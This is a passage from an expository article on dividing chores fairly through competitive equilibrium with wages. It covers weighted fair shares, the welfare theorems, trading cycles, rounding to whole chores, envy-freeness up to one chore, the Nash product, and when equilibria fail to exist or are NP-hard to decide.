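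This proof needs two assumptions that the proof for equal duties does not. Disutility must rise in proportion to the amount of work, and people must be able to consider bundles that contain more than one unit of a chore. For example, if Tom's duty is twice Ruth's, he compares his bundle with double hers, which may contain more of some chore than there is to do.

The same reasoning extends fair share to agents with unequal earning requirements. If agent i must earn a third of the total, doing a third of every chore earns exactly that amount, so i's disutility in equilibrium is at most a third of i's disutility from doing all the chores.

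Brânzei and Sandomirskiy work through a case with two chores. Let Ruth be the half-time worker, with disutilities of (1, 8) and an earning requirement of 1, and let Tom be the full-time worker, with disutilities of (1, 2) and a requirement of 2. Both dislike b more than a, but Ruth dislikes it far more. There are two equilibria:

| Wages (a, b) | Ruth does | Tom does | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
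| (1, 2) | all of a | all of b | (1, 2) |
| (1/3, 8/3) | all of a, 1/4 of b | 3/4 of b | (3, 3/2) |

At wages of (1, 2), Ruth's ratio of disutility to wage is 1 for a and 4 for b, so she does a and earns 1. Tom's ratio is 1 for both chores, and doing all of b earns him the 2 he needs. Ruth prefers her own bundle, which gives her a disutility of 1, to half of Tom's, which would give her 4. Tom is indifferent between his own bundle and double Ruth's, two units of a, because each gives him a disutility of 2. Without the adjustment he would envy Ruth, since her actual bundle would give him a disutility of only 1.

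At wages of (1/3, 8/3), Ruth's ratio is 3 for both chores. She earns 1/3 from a and 2/3 from a quarter of b. Tom's ratio is 3 for a and 3/4 for b, so he does only b and earns 3/4 × 8/3 = 2. Now Ruth is the one who is indifferent, because half of Tom's bundle would give her a disutility of 3, the same as her own bundle does. Twice her bundle would give Tom a disutility of 3, which is double his actual disutility.

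Ruth's weighted fair share is a third of 9, or 3, and Tom's is two thirds of 3, or 2. In each equilibrium, one of them gets exactly their fair share and the other gets the whole gain, as in the lopsided equilibria for equal duties. Ruth's disutility is three times as high in one equilibrium as in another, although her duty is the same.

When chores can't be split, bundles can't be sized exactly, so fairness requires a weaker standard. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) defines a division as weighted envy-free up to one chore if anyone who envies another person, after adjusting for how much each is obliged to do, would not envy them without some single chore in their own bundle.

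Duties can also depend on the chores people bring. In the exchange model, Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues weight each person by the total wage of their initial chores, so someone who brings chores with a higher total wage should bear more disutility. These weights depend on the equilibrium wages, so if there are several equilibria, people may disagree about the size of each person's duty as well as about who should do what.

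## Efficiency: what it guarantees, and how few chores are shared

The argument that no group gains by leaving also applies to the group of all n people, so every equilibrium is efficient. This is the first welfare theorem. By the second welfare theorem, a near-converse, almost any efficient division is an equilibrium if people's earning requirements can differ. Both theorems rest on a simple description of efficient divisions, which also shows that people need to share very few chores. This is useful when chores can't be split at all.

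### Every equilibrium is efficient

Take an equilibrium with any earning requirements Bᵢ, and suppose another division would make Ruth better off and nobody worse off. By the same reasoning as for breakaway groups, Ruth's new bundle earns less than her requirement at the equilibrium wages. Nobody else's new bundle earns more than their requirement, because they could then do slightly less of each chore in it, still meet the requirement, and be better off than in the equilibrium. Together, the new bundles therefore earn less than the sum of the requirements. But they contain all the chores, which earn exactly that sum, so no such division exists.

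The proof uses the zero-wage condition at the step where someone does slightly less. Doing less helps only if the person dislikes something in their bundle. A bundle that earns too much must contain a chore with a positive wage, and the condition ensures that everyone dislikes every such chore. In the earlier example without the condition, Tom didn't mind chore a, which paid 4/3. The better division has him do all of it, so he earns 4/3 instead of 1, but doing less would not make him happier. Ruth earns 2/3, so the total is still 2 and there is no contradiction. From here on, we again assume that everyone dislikes every chore.

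The theorem doesn't depend on how much people have to earn, and *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (2025) states it without earning requirements. In that version, a division is efficient if there are wages at which each person does only chores with their lowest ratio of disutility to wage. What each person earns at those wages can serve as their requirement.

### Trading cycles

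A division can be wasteful even if no two people could gain by swapping. Add a third person, Mira, and a third chore, c, with these disutilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Tom | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mira | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Ruth does a, Tom does b and Mira does c, so each has a disutility of 2. Ruth saves 2 for each unit of a that she hands to Tom, so she would accept at most 0.4 units of b in return. Tom would need to hand over at least 0.5, so they can't both gain from a trade. The same is true of the other two pairs. But if Ruth passes a to Tom, Tom passes b to Mira and Mira passes c to Ruth, everyone's disutility falls to 1.

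To test for such a cycle, number the people and the chores so that person 1 does some of chore 1 and passes part of it to person 2, and so on round the circle. For three people, compute

π = (u₁₁/u₂₁) × (u₂₂/u₃₂) × (u₃₃/u₁₃)

Each factor is the ratio of the giver's disutility to the receiver's for the chore that changes hands. Here, π is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, whereas for a swap between Ruth and Tom it is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. If π exceeds 1, everyone in the cycle can gain. When the amounts exchanged leave persons 2 and 3 no better or worse off, person 1 sheds π times as much disutility as they take on. Person 1 can then take on slightly more so that the others gain too.

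Brânzei and Sandomirskiy prove that these cycles account for all waste: a division is efficient exactly when no trading cycle has a π above 1. The proof of the other direction constructs a weight wᵢ for each person. Give someone who does some work a weight of 1. For anyone else, look at all the chains of handovers that lead from the first person to them, multiply the factors along each chain, and take the largest product. A largest product exists because going round a cycle never increases it. If person i does some of chore a, any chain that reaches i can continue to person j by handing over some of a, so wⱼ is at least wᵢuᵢₐ/uⱼₐ. In other words:

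if person i does some of chore a, then wᵢuᵢₐ ≤ wⱼuⱼₐ for every person j

Each chore therefore goes only to people whose weighted disutility for it is lowest, so no other division has a smaller weighted total w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ. A division that helped someone and hurt nobody would have a smaller total, so the original division is efficient.

### From an efficient division to an equilibrium

With weights of 1/Uᵢ, this condition is the wage-free test for an equilibrium with equal earnings. If people must earn different amounts Bᵢ, the weights become Bᵢ/Uᵢ. An efficient division satisfies the condition for some set of weights, while an equilibrium must satisfy it for the weights Bᵢ/Uᵢ.

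It follows that any efficient division in which everyone does something unpleasant is an equilibrium for suitable earning requirements, which is the second welfare theorem. Using the weights of the efficient division, we set the wage of each chore to its lowest weighted disutility, so that pₐ = wᵢuᵢₐ for anyone who does some of a. Person i's ratio of disutility to wage is then 1/wᵢ for the chores they do and at least 1/wᵢ for all others. Their bundle earns wᵢUᵢ, so we set Bᵢ to that amount.

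For example, let Ruth's disutilities be (1, 2) and Tom's (2, 1) again, and suppose Tom does all of b and a tenth of a. Ruth's disutility is 0.9 and Tom's is 1.2. Since they share a, which Tom dislikes twice as much as Ruth does, Ruth's weight must be twice his. Weights of 4/3 for Ruth and 2/3 for Tom give wages of 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b. At these wages Ruth earns 1.2 and Tom earns 0.8, so this division is an equilibrium if those are the amounts they are required to earn.

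The theorem excludes divisions that leave someone with nothing unpleasant to do, since that person's requirement would have to be zero. Giving all the work to Tom therefore falls outside the definition, even though it is efficient. The definition does allow a division in which he does all of b and 99 percent of a, which is hardly fairer. The competitive rule is fair because it makes the requirements equal.

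### Why people share at most n − 1 chores

With two people, an efficient division depends on the ratio of Ruth's disutility to Tom's for each chore. Ruth does the chores with the lowest ratios and Tom does those with the highest, because otherwise both could gain by swapping work. They need to share at most one chore, on the boundary between their two groups.

For larger groups, draw a point for each person and each chore, and link every person to the chores they do. An equal split has n × m links. Suppose the graph of an efficient division contains a loop, as it does when Ruth and Tom both do some of a and some of b. People on the loop could trade in either direction. The value of π in one direction is 1 divided by its value in the other, and neither can exceed 1, so both equal 1. A trade round the loop can therefore leave everyone exactly as well off as before. If they keep trading until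 someone runs out of a chore, that person's link to the chore disappears, which breaks the loop. No new link appears, because everyone on the loop was already doing both of the chores they trade.

Repeating this removes every loop without changing anyone's disutility, so the division remains efficient. If it was an equilibrium, it remains one at the same wages.

A graph with n + m points and no loops has at most n + m − 1 links. Each of the m chores needs one link to a person who does it, which leaves at most n − 1 links for sharing. So people need to share at most n − 1 chores, however many there are. If ten flatmates divide a hundred chores, at least 91 of the chores can each be done by one person.

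Loops occur only when disutilities satisfy an exact equation. Ruth and Tom can share both a and b efficiently only if Ruth's ratio of disutility for a to disutility for b equals Tom's. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy show that when no such equation holds, each set of efficient disutilities comes from only one division. Their algorithm for finding every equilibrium works through graphs of this kind. People who report their dislikes in round numbers may well produce loops, though, and the trades above then reduce the sharing without making anyone worse off.

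### Efficiency and total disutility

An efficient division need not have the smallest total disutility. The running example has three equilibria, all of them efficient. The total is 2 in the equilibrium where Ruth and Tom each do one whole chore, and 2.25 in each of the other two. Moving from the equilibrium where Ruth's disutility is 3/4 and Tom's is 3/2 to the one where both are 1 would lower the total but make Ruth worse off.

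Each equilibrium minimizes a weighted total of disutilities. For the one with disutilities of (3/4, 3/2), Ruth's disutility counts twice as much as Tom's, and the weighted total is 3. With the same weights, the (1, 1) equilibrium also has a total of 3, and the third equilibrium has a total of 3.75. The weights depend on the equilibrium, so minimizing the weighted total is not an independent reason to prefer it.

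An unweighted total requires comparable units, and people's reports don't provide them for either chores or goods. If Ruth reports (10, 20) instead of (1, 2), the equilibria stay the same, but their totals change from 2, 2.25 and 2.25 to 11, 9 and 15.75, so the second equilibrium now has the smallest total instead of the first. With Ruth's new report, a rule that minimized the total over all divisions would give Tom every chore, for a total of 3.

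Spliddit gives everyone the same number of points to distribute, which removes the reward for writing larger numbers across the board. But a rule that minimizes total disutility can still be unfair. In the earlier example with similar tastes, Ruth's disutilities are (1, 3) and Tom's are (1, 2). Rescaled to add up to 1, they are (1/4, 3/4) and (1/3, 2/3). The total is smallest when Ruth does a and Tom does b. Tom then bears two thirds of his disutility from the whole pile, when his fair share is half. The competitive rule also gives Ruth a third of b.

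### Rounding an equilibrium

Some chores can't be split. If two people have only one such chore, whoever does it will envy the other, so no rule can guarantee envy-freeness.

An exact equilibrium in whole chores may not exist, even when people must earn different amounts. In an example from *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes*, three people have the same disutilities for three chores. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 4, and the people must earn 4, 5 and 6. If each does one chore, the person who must earn 6 gets the worst one. But the other two chores together pay at least 9 and have a disutility of only 3, so that person would rather do both. The other ways to divide the chores also fail, and there is no equilibrium for any earning requirements close to these.

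Starting from a divisible equilibrium in which at most n − 1 chores are shared is more promising. Rounding means giving each shared chore to one of the people who share it. Everyone still does only chores with their lowest ratio of disutility to wage, so by the first welfare theorem the result is efficient even compared with divisions that split chores. This is stronger than being efficient among whole divisions, as an example with two chores, a and b, shows. Ruth's disutilities are (4, 5) and Tom's are (1, 4), and Ruth does a while Tom does b. No other whole division helps one without hurting the other, but if Ruth could trade all of a for a quarter of b, her disutility would fall from 4 to 1.25 and Tom's would stay at 4.

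What rounding disturbs is earnings. Siddharth Barman and Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy found a way to limit the damage for goods, which Brânzei and Sandomirskiy adapt to chores:

1. Remove all loops from the graph, and pick a person to start from in each connected part.
2. Give everyone the chores that only they do.
3. Let the starting person take on shared chores, one at a time, as long as their earnings don't exceed their requirement.
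4. Give each shared chore they leave to one of the other people who share it. Those people then take their turns in the same way.

Everyone ends up within one chore of the required earnings of 1. Each person would earn at most 1 if some chore were removed from their bundle, and at least 1 if some chore were added.

It follows that the division is proportional up to one chore, which means that each person's disutility, leaving out one of their chores, is at most their fair share. This is because the remaining chores earn the person at most 1 at their lowest ratio of disutility to earnings, while one n-th of all the chores would earn exactly 1 at a ratio that is no lower. It also follows that nobody would envy another person if one chore were removed from their own bundle and some chore were added to the other person's.

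The running example shows that the second guarantee is weak. At wages of 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b, Ruth and Tom share a, and Tom does b. If the procedure starts with Tom, he keeps b and leaves a to Ruth, which is a good outcome. If it starts with Ruth, she declines a because it pays more than 1, and Tom ends up with both chores and Ruth with none. This allocation still passes both tests, because without a, Tom's disutility would be 1, which is below his fair share of 1.5 and below the 2 he would have from Ruth's empty bundle with a added to it.

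A better rounding procedure would not always help. *Constant-Factor EFX Exists for Chores* (Garg, Murhekar and Qin, 2024) gives an example with three people and four chores. One chore pays 2, and two people each earn 1 by doing half of it. The third person does the other three chores, which pay 1 in total. Whichever of the first two people is given the whole first chore, the other has no work while the third person has three chores.

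The remedy is to cap the total that people can earn from any one chore, so that several people can't all earn what they need from the same well-paid chore and some must do other chores. An equilibrium with caps exists exactly when the caps add up to at least the total that people must earn. With caps of 1/2 and at least 2n chores, the equilibrium can be rounded so that everyone earns at least 1/2, and nobody earns more than 1 after setting aside their two best-paid chores. The resulting allocation is efficient, and without those two chores, nobody has more than twice the disutility they would have from anyone else's bundle. When there are fewer chores, a separate method gives each person at most two.

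### Efficient and envy-free up to one chore

A more natural standard is envy-freeness up to one chore, the equal-duty version of the test described earlier, in which only the envious person's bundle loses a chore. On its own, this standard is easy to meet, but the resulting allocation can be very wasteful. Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations of Chores under Bivalued Preferences*, describe two people who each barely mind one chore and hate the other. Giving each person the chore they hate passes the test, because removing that chore would leave them with nothing to do.

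For years, it was an open question whether a division can always be both efficient and envy-free up to one chore. For whole goods, the division with the largest Nash product has both properties, but researchers knew of no similar method for chores, and most turned to wages instead. A division is efficient and envy-free up to one chore if everyone does only chores with their lowest ratio of disutility to wage, and earnings are equal up to one chore, meaning that each person's bundle, without some chore, pays no more than anyone else's. It is envy-free up to one chore because a person's disutility from their reduced bundle is their lowest ratio times its pay, while their disutility from anyone else's bundle is at least that ratio times that bundle's pay.

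*How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* (Ebadian, Peters and Shah, 2021) and a 2021 paper by Garg and colleagues both used this market equilibrium approach to find fast algorithms for the case in which each person finds each chore either easy or hard, with the same two disutility values for everyone. The algorithm by Garg and colleagues first gives each chore to someone who minds it least. It then moves chores from people who earn a lot to people who earn little, adjusting wages so that everyone does only chores with their lowest ratio of disutility to wage. *New Algorithms for the Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Garg, Murhekar and Qin, 2022) added the cases of three people and of larger groups with at most two different sets of disutilities.

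Extending this to everyone was hard because nobody could show that the procedure would always stop. With goods, raising prices and moving items both move the same measure of progress in one direction, but with chores they can move it in opposite directions.

Ryoga Mahara settled the question in 2025. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* proves that, with additive disutilities, there is always a whole division that is efficient and envy-free up to one chore. The proof uses wages but doesn't start from an equilibrium with equal earnings. It has three steps:

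1. Give each person a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and consider the whole divisions with the smallest weighted total disutility. As in the second welfare theorem, the weights determine a wage for each chore.
2. For each person, mark all the sets of weights at which one of these divisions makes that person a lowest earner. A result from topology, the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, shows that some set of weights is marked for everyone. The lemma requires every set of weights to be marked for somebody whose weight is positive. This holds because, if one person's weight is practically zero, the chores go to people with very low weights, and anyone with a weight of at least 1/n does nothing and earns nothing.
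3. At these weights, the divisions that make different people the lowest earner may themselves differ, so an algorithm has to find a single division that works for everyone. Mahara first changes the disutilities very slightly to remove any loops. At most n − 1 chores can then move between people without raising the weighted total. The algorithm passes these chores along chains, away from people who earn too much, until earnings are equal up to one chore. This takes a number of rounds on the order of n³.

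The resulting division is a market equilibrium for whatever amounts people end up earning, though the proof doesn't start from a market. The theorem also covers unequal duties and the stronger form of efficiency, which compares the division even with ones that split chores. For any fixed number of people, Mahara gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an efficient division that is envy-free up to one chore.

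Additivity is essential. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives a counterexample for two people whose chores overlap, as two errands do when one trip covers both. All the chores together have a disutility of 7. In the most balanced efficient divisions, one person has a disutility of 5 and the other has 4. Because of the overlaps, removing any one chore from the first person's bundle leaves its disutility at 5, so that person still envies the other.

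A stricter test, envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), requires that removing any one chore from an envious person's bundle, even the least unpleasant, would end the envy. Garg, Murhekar and Qin showed in 2022 that EFX can conflict with the stronger form of efficiency even for two people. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026), by Wentao He and Biaoshuai Tao, shows that some problems with additive disutilities have no EFX division.

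Approximate versions exist. Garg and colleagues (2024) prove that there is always a division in which each person, after dropping any one of their chores, has at most four times the disutility they would have from anyone else's bundle. They start from the equilibrium with capped earnings, then let people who still envy others too much exchange a single well-paid chore for another person's whole bundle. After these exchanges, the division may no longer be efficient. *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (2025) reduces the factor from four to two, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026) shows how to quickly compute a division with a constant factor.

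## The Nash product and the existence of an equilibrium

An equilibrium may not exist when chores are indivisible, but at least one always exists when chores are divisible and everyone is able to do every chore. The proof uses the Nash product, which for chores is the product of everyone's disutilities, U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ. The equilibrium for goods is the division that maximizes the product of utilities, while the equilibria for chores are critical points of the product of disutilities, which can be local maxima, local minima or neither.

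### The critical-point theorem

A disutility profile lists everyone's disutility in a division. With two people, each profile is a point in a plane. In the running example, where Ruth's disutilities are (1, 2) and Tom's are (2, 1), the profiles of all possible divisions fill a four-sided figure. Its corners are (3, 0), where Ruth does everything; (0, 3), where Tom does everything; (1, 1), where each does the chore they mind less; and (2, 2), where each does the chore they mind more. The efficient frontier, the set of profiles that efficient divisions produce, consists of the two edges that meet at (1, 1).

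Profiles with the same Nash product form a curve, or a surface if there are more than two people. A profile with only positive disutilities is a critical point if the tangent to the curve at that point has the whole figure on one side. For larger groups, the tangent is a plane. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that a division of chores is competitive exactly when its profile meets three conditions:

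- everyone's disutility is positive;
- the profile is on the efficient frontier;
- the profile is a critical point of the Nash product.

The tangent plane at a profile U contains the profiles V for which V₁/U₁ + … + Vₙ/Uₙ = n. At an efficient critical point, all the other profiles lie on this plane or on the side away from zero, so the condition is

V₁/U₁ + … + Vₙ/Uₙ ≥ n for the profile V of every division

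In the running example, checking the four corners is enough. At (1, 1) the condition is V₁ + V₂ ≥ 2, and the values of the left side at the corners are 3, 3, 2 and 4. At (3/4, 3/2) the condition simplifies to 2V₁ + V₂ ≥ 3, and the values are 6, 3, 3 and 6. The tangent at (3/4, 3/2) contains the whole edge from (0, 3) to (1, 1). The profile (0.9, 1.2) is on the same edge but is not a critical point, because V₁/0.9 + V₂/1.2 is only about 1.94 at (1, 1), below the required 2.

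### Why the theorem holds

For additive disutilities, the theorem follows from the wage-free test. The left side of the condition is the sum of people's disutilities, each weighted by 1/Uᵢ. This sum is exactly n for the division with profile U, so the condition means that no other division has a smaller sum. That happens exactly when each chore goes only to people whose weighted disutility for it is lowest, which is the wage-free test.

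Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove the theorem for all convex disutilities that double when the bundle doubles, not only additive ones. It also covers the two flatmates who tire as they work, with disutility x² + y². Doubling their work quadruples this disutility, but √(x² + y²) does double and ranks all bundles in the same order, and the equilibria depend only on how people rank bundles.

Every equilibrium is a critical point. To see this, let U be the disutility profile of an equilibrium and V that of any other division, and let eᵢ be what person i's bundle in the other division would earn at the equilibrium wages. If eᵢ is positive, scaling that bundle by 1/eᵢ makes it earn 1 and gives it a disutility of Vᵢ/eᵢ. Person i could have chosen the scaled bundle in the equilibrium, so Vᵢ/eᵢ ≥ Uᵢ, or Vᵢ/Uᵢ ≥ eᵢ. This also holds if eᵢ is zero. All the chores together pay n, so adding up these inequalities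 gives ΣVᵢ/Uᵢ ≥ n, which is the condition for a critical point.

The proof of the converse starts from an efficient critical point and constructs wages at which no other set of bundles with the same total pay has a smaller weighted total of disutilities. Everyone must then earn the same amount. Suppose Ruth earned less than Tom. Each person's disutility contributes 1 to the weighted total, so Ruth would add more per unit of wage than Tom. Halving her bundle and letting Tom earn the pay she gives up would reduce the weighted total without changing the total pay, contradicting the choice of wages.

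If people have different earning requirements Bᵢ, the theorem still holds with each disutility raised to the power Bᵢ.

### The product along the frontier

We can't find an equilibrium by maximizing or minimizing the Nash product over all divisions. The smallest product is zero, which a group can reach by leaving someone with no work. The division with the largest product is wasteful. In the running example, the largest product is 4, at the profile (2, 2), where each person does the chore they mind more. This profile is also a critical point, since V₁ + V₂ is at most 4 for every division, but it isn't on the efficient frontier. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy therefore point out that it is unclear how global optimization methods could find an equilibrium.

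Following the frontier from one end to the other shows where the equilibria are:

| Division | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| Tom does everything | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Tom does all of b and 1/4 of a | (3/4, 3/2) | 9/8 |
| Ruth does a, Tom does b | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Ruth does all of a and 1/4 of b | (3/2, 3/4) | 9/8 |
| Ruth does everything | (3, 0) | 0 |

When Tom does all of b and a fraction x of a, the product is (1 − x)(1 + 2x) = 1 + x − 2x². It rises from 1 at x = 0 to 9/8 at x = 1/4, then falls to zero at x = 1. The other half of the frontier is a mirror image, so the equal outcome is a local minimum between two local maxima. A group that started near the equal outcome and kept making small changes that increased the product would end at one of the lopsided outcomes.

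An equilibrium can also be neither a maximum nor a minimum of the product. In the earlier example of unequal duties, the half-time worker Ruth has disutilities of (1, 8) and the full-time worker Tom has (1, 2), so the relevant product is U₁ × U₂². If Tom starts with both chores and a is gradually moved to Ruth, the product rises from zero to 4. Its slope reaches zero when Ruth has all of a, which is the equilibrium with disutilities of (1, 2). If Ruth then starts taking over b, the product rises again and reaches 6.75 at the other equilibrium, where she does a quarter of b.

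With larger groups, the Nash product can have saddle points, where it rises in some directions and falls in others. Suppose Ruth and Tom join a second pair who have two chores of their own, c and d, with the same disutilities as in the running example. Each person has a disutility of 10 for each of the other pair's chores. One equilibrium combines the equal outcome for Ruth and Tom with a lopsided outcome for the second pair. Moving a little of a from Ruth to Tom raises the product, while moving a little of the second pair's shared chore in either direction lowers it.

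Chores differ from goods because of the shape of the product's level surfaces. At an efficient critical point for goods, the feasible profiles lie on one side of the tangent plane and the profiles with a larger product lie on the other, so the point must be the maximum. For chores, both sets lie on the same side and can overlap, so the argument that goods have a single outcome does not carry over.

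### Why an equilibrium exists

The division with the largest product on the efficient frontier is always an equilibrium, although the one with the largest product over all divisions is wasteful. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove this by starting with a high value of the product and lowering it until the surface of points with that value first touches the frontier.

For the proof, suppose each person i has a positive limit Lᵢ on their disutility. A set of limits is workable if some division keeps everyone within their limit. Let D be the largest disutility anyone would have from doing all the chores, and let S be the sum of the limits.

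1. Limits that add up to at least D are always workable. Give each person i a fraction Lᵢ/S of every chore. Their disutility is at most D × Lᵢ/S, which is no more than Lᵢ.
2. If the product of the limits is λ, their sum is at least n times the n-th root of λ, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean. So if λ is at least (D/n)ⁿ, all limits with that product are workable.
3. Now lower λ. It can't go all the way to zero, because at least one chore is unpleasant to everyone and somebody has to do it, so the limits can't all be arbitrarily small. There is therefore a lowest positive level, λ*, at which all limits with a product of λ* or more are still workable.
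4. At this level, the surface touches the boundary of the workable set at some point U*. The workable set is convex, because mixing two divisions keeps everyone within a mixture of their limits. Some plane through U* therefore has all workable limits on one side.
5. All limits with a product of at least λ* are workable, so they are on the same side too. The only plane through U* that has them all on one side is the tangent plane of the product. Every division's profile V therefore satisfies V₁/U₁* + … + Vₙ/Uₙ* ≥ n.

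Some division keeps everyone within the limits U*. In that division everyone must be exactly at their limit, since otherwise the sum would be less than n. For the same reason, no division makes someone better off than at U* without making someone else worse off. So the division is efficient and its profile U* is a critical point. By the theorem, the division is an equilibrium.

In the running example, D is 3, so all limits with a product of at least 9/4 are workable. As the level falls, the curve first touches the frontier when the level reaches 9/8, and it touches at both lopsided equilibria. The equal outcome has a product of 1, which is below 9/8, so the method doesn't find it.

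Economists already knew from more general results that an equilibrium exists. This proof also gives a way to find one, but the calculation is still not easy. The frontier is not a convex set, so a search along it can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest.

### Only the disutilities matter

The theorem lets us find the equilibrium disutilities from the set of possible disutility profiles alone, without knowing the wages or who does which chore.

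The description of the chores therefore doesn't matter as long as it leaves the possible profiles unchanged. Suppose the flatmates replace "dishes" on their list with "breakfast dishes" and "dinner dishes", each half as unpleasant to everyone as the original chore. The possible profiles are the same as before, so the equilibrium disutilities are too, and nobody can gain by splitting a chore into identical pieces.

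It also follows, as Brânzei and Sandomirskiy state, that if a division is competitive, so is any other division that gives everyone the same disutilities.

This property also connects the rule to bargaining theory, which often describes a problem only by the outcomes people can reach. For goods, the competitive outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, the feasible profile with the largest product of utilities. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that earlier work had already proposed a natural extension to problems where the feasible set is not convex, which selects all the critical points of the product among efficient outcomes. The competitive rule for chores selects the same kind of points, although its definition starts from wages.

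### Disliking a chore and being unable to do it

The existence proof assumes that everyone can do every chore, however much they hate it. *On the Existence of Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a computer science professor who may not be able to teach a music course. We can give a value of zero to a good that someone has no use for, but a chore that someone cannot do has infinite disutility, and an equilibrium may then not exist.

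To see what goes wrong, let Ruth's disutilities be (1, M), with M above 2, and Tom's be (1, 2). Both dislike b more than a, but Ruth dislikes it more strongly than Tom. Suppose Ruth does all of a and a fraction y of b. Since they share b, their ratios for it must be equal:

M/(1 + My) = 2/(2 − 2y)

The solution is y = (M − 1)/(2M), and this is the only equilibrium. Ruth's disutility is (M + 1)/2, which is her fair share, and Tom's is (M + 1)/M.

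| M | Wages (a, b) | Ruth's part of b | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1/2, 3/2) | 1/3 | (2, 4/3) |
| 10 | (2/11, 20/11) | 9/20 | (5.5, 1.1) |
| 100 | (2/101, 200/101) | 99/200 | (50.5, 1.01) |

In equilibrium, Ruth does more of b the more she hates it. a can't pay well, because Tom would then want to do it too, and too little of b would get done. Ruth therefore can't earn enough from a alone and has to make up the difference with b. For M = 10, a division in which Ruth does all of a and part of b is efficient, and it is envy-free if her part of b is between 1/4 and 9/20. Tom envies her if she does less, and she envies Tom if she does more. In equilibrium she does 9/20 of b, the worst share in this range for her.

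As M grows, Ruth's share of b approaches one half and her disutility grows without limit. She therefore can't avoid a chore by entering a huge number for it.

Now suppose Ruth can't do b. Tom must do all of it, so his disutility is at least 2. Ruth's bundle contains at most one unit of a, which would give Tom a disutility of no more than 1. Tom therefore envies Ruth in every division. Since every equilibrium is envy-free, there is no equilibrium.

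The existence proof fails at its first step because Ruth's disutility from the whole pile is infinite. Limits are workable only if Tom's is at least 2. But for any λ, however large, some limits with product λ allow Tom less than 2, such as λ for Ruth and 1 for Tom. The surface of limits with product λ therefore never fits inside the workable set, so lowering it can't produce a first point of contact.

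No other rule could guarantee envy-freeness in this case, because no envy-free division exists. A group could still use wages if it gave up equal earnings. If Tom had to earn 2 and Ruth 1, wages of 1 for a and 2 for b would lead Ruth to do a and Tom to do b, but Tom would have to accept earning twice as much as Ruth because she lacks a skill.

A single missing skill can have this effect in a group of any size. In an example by Chaudhury and colleagues, everyone has a disutility of 1 for each chore except the last. For ten people and five chores, the last chore has a disutility of 50 for nine of the people, and the tenth can't do it. At least one of the nine must have a disutility of at least 50/9, or about 5.6. That person would have a disutility of at most 4 from the tenth person's bundle, so they envy the tenth person however the group divides the work.

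### When an equilibrium still exists

When some people can't do some chores, an equilibrium still exists if any two people can do either exactly the same chores or none in common. The problem then splits into separate groups, such as electricians who can do all the wiring and plumbers who can do all the plumbing. Everyone in a group can do all of that group's chores, so the existence proof applies to each group. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* notes that each group's problem can also be solved separately. The wages for each group's chores add up to the number of people in it.

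In the exchange model, where people start with chores of their own, this condition is not enough. Suppose Ruth can only do a and Tom can only do b, and Ruth brings all of a and half of b, while Tom brings the other half of b. Tom needs to earn only enough to pay for half of b, so he does half of it, and nobody does the rest. Chaudhury and colleagues rule out such cases with a second condition. If we draw an arrow from one person to another whenever the second can do some chore that the first brings, it must be possible to get from anyone to anyone else by following the arrows. The example fails this condition because Ruth can't do b, so there is no arrow from Tom to her. With equal earning requirements, the second condition always holds as long as everyone can do something, since each person in effect brings an equal part of every chore.

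The first condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Ruth's disutilities are (1, 3), while Tom can only do b, with a disutility of 1. Their abilities only partly overlap, but two equilibria exist. At wages of (1, 1), Ruth does a and Tom does b. At wages of (1/2, 3/2), Ruth does all of a and a third of b, and Tom does the rest.

Other people's skills can determine which of these equilibria is possible. In an example from the 2020 paper by Chaudhury and colleagues, Mira joins Ruth and Tom, and there is a third chore, c, which only she can do. Ruth and Tom must together earn 2 from a and b, so a and b pay at least 2 in total, and c pays at most 1.

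- **Mira can also do b, and dislikes it as much as c.** She does c only if it pays at least as much as b. So b pays at most 1, and only the equilibrium with wages of (1, 1) for a and b remains.
- **Mira can also do a, and dislikes it half as much as c.** She does c only if it pays at least twice as much as a. So a pays at most 1/2, and only the equilibrium with wages of (1/2, 3/2) remains.

If Mira could do all three chores, with these same disutilities, a and b could pay at most 1.5 in total. But they must pay at least 2, so there would be no equilibrium.

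### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

With many people, such constraints become very hard to reconcile. Chaudhury and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", has three conditions, at least one of which must hold.

The proof represents each variable by a pair of people like Ruth and Tom. Wages of (1, 1) mean "true" and wages of (1/2, 3/2) mean "false", so k variables give 2ᵏ combinations. Each clause adds four people and three chores that only they can do. If none of the clause's three alternatives holds, its chores must pay more in total than these four people need to earn, so they stop before finishing the work. If every clause has at least one alternative that holds, there are wages at which all the work gets done.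 The chore problem therefore has an equilibrium exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. This holds even when everyone must earn the same amount, and also for approximate equilibria that leave almost a twelfth of a chore undone. Unless P = NP, no quick test can identify exactly which problems have an equilibrium. For goods, such a test exists even in the exchange model.

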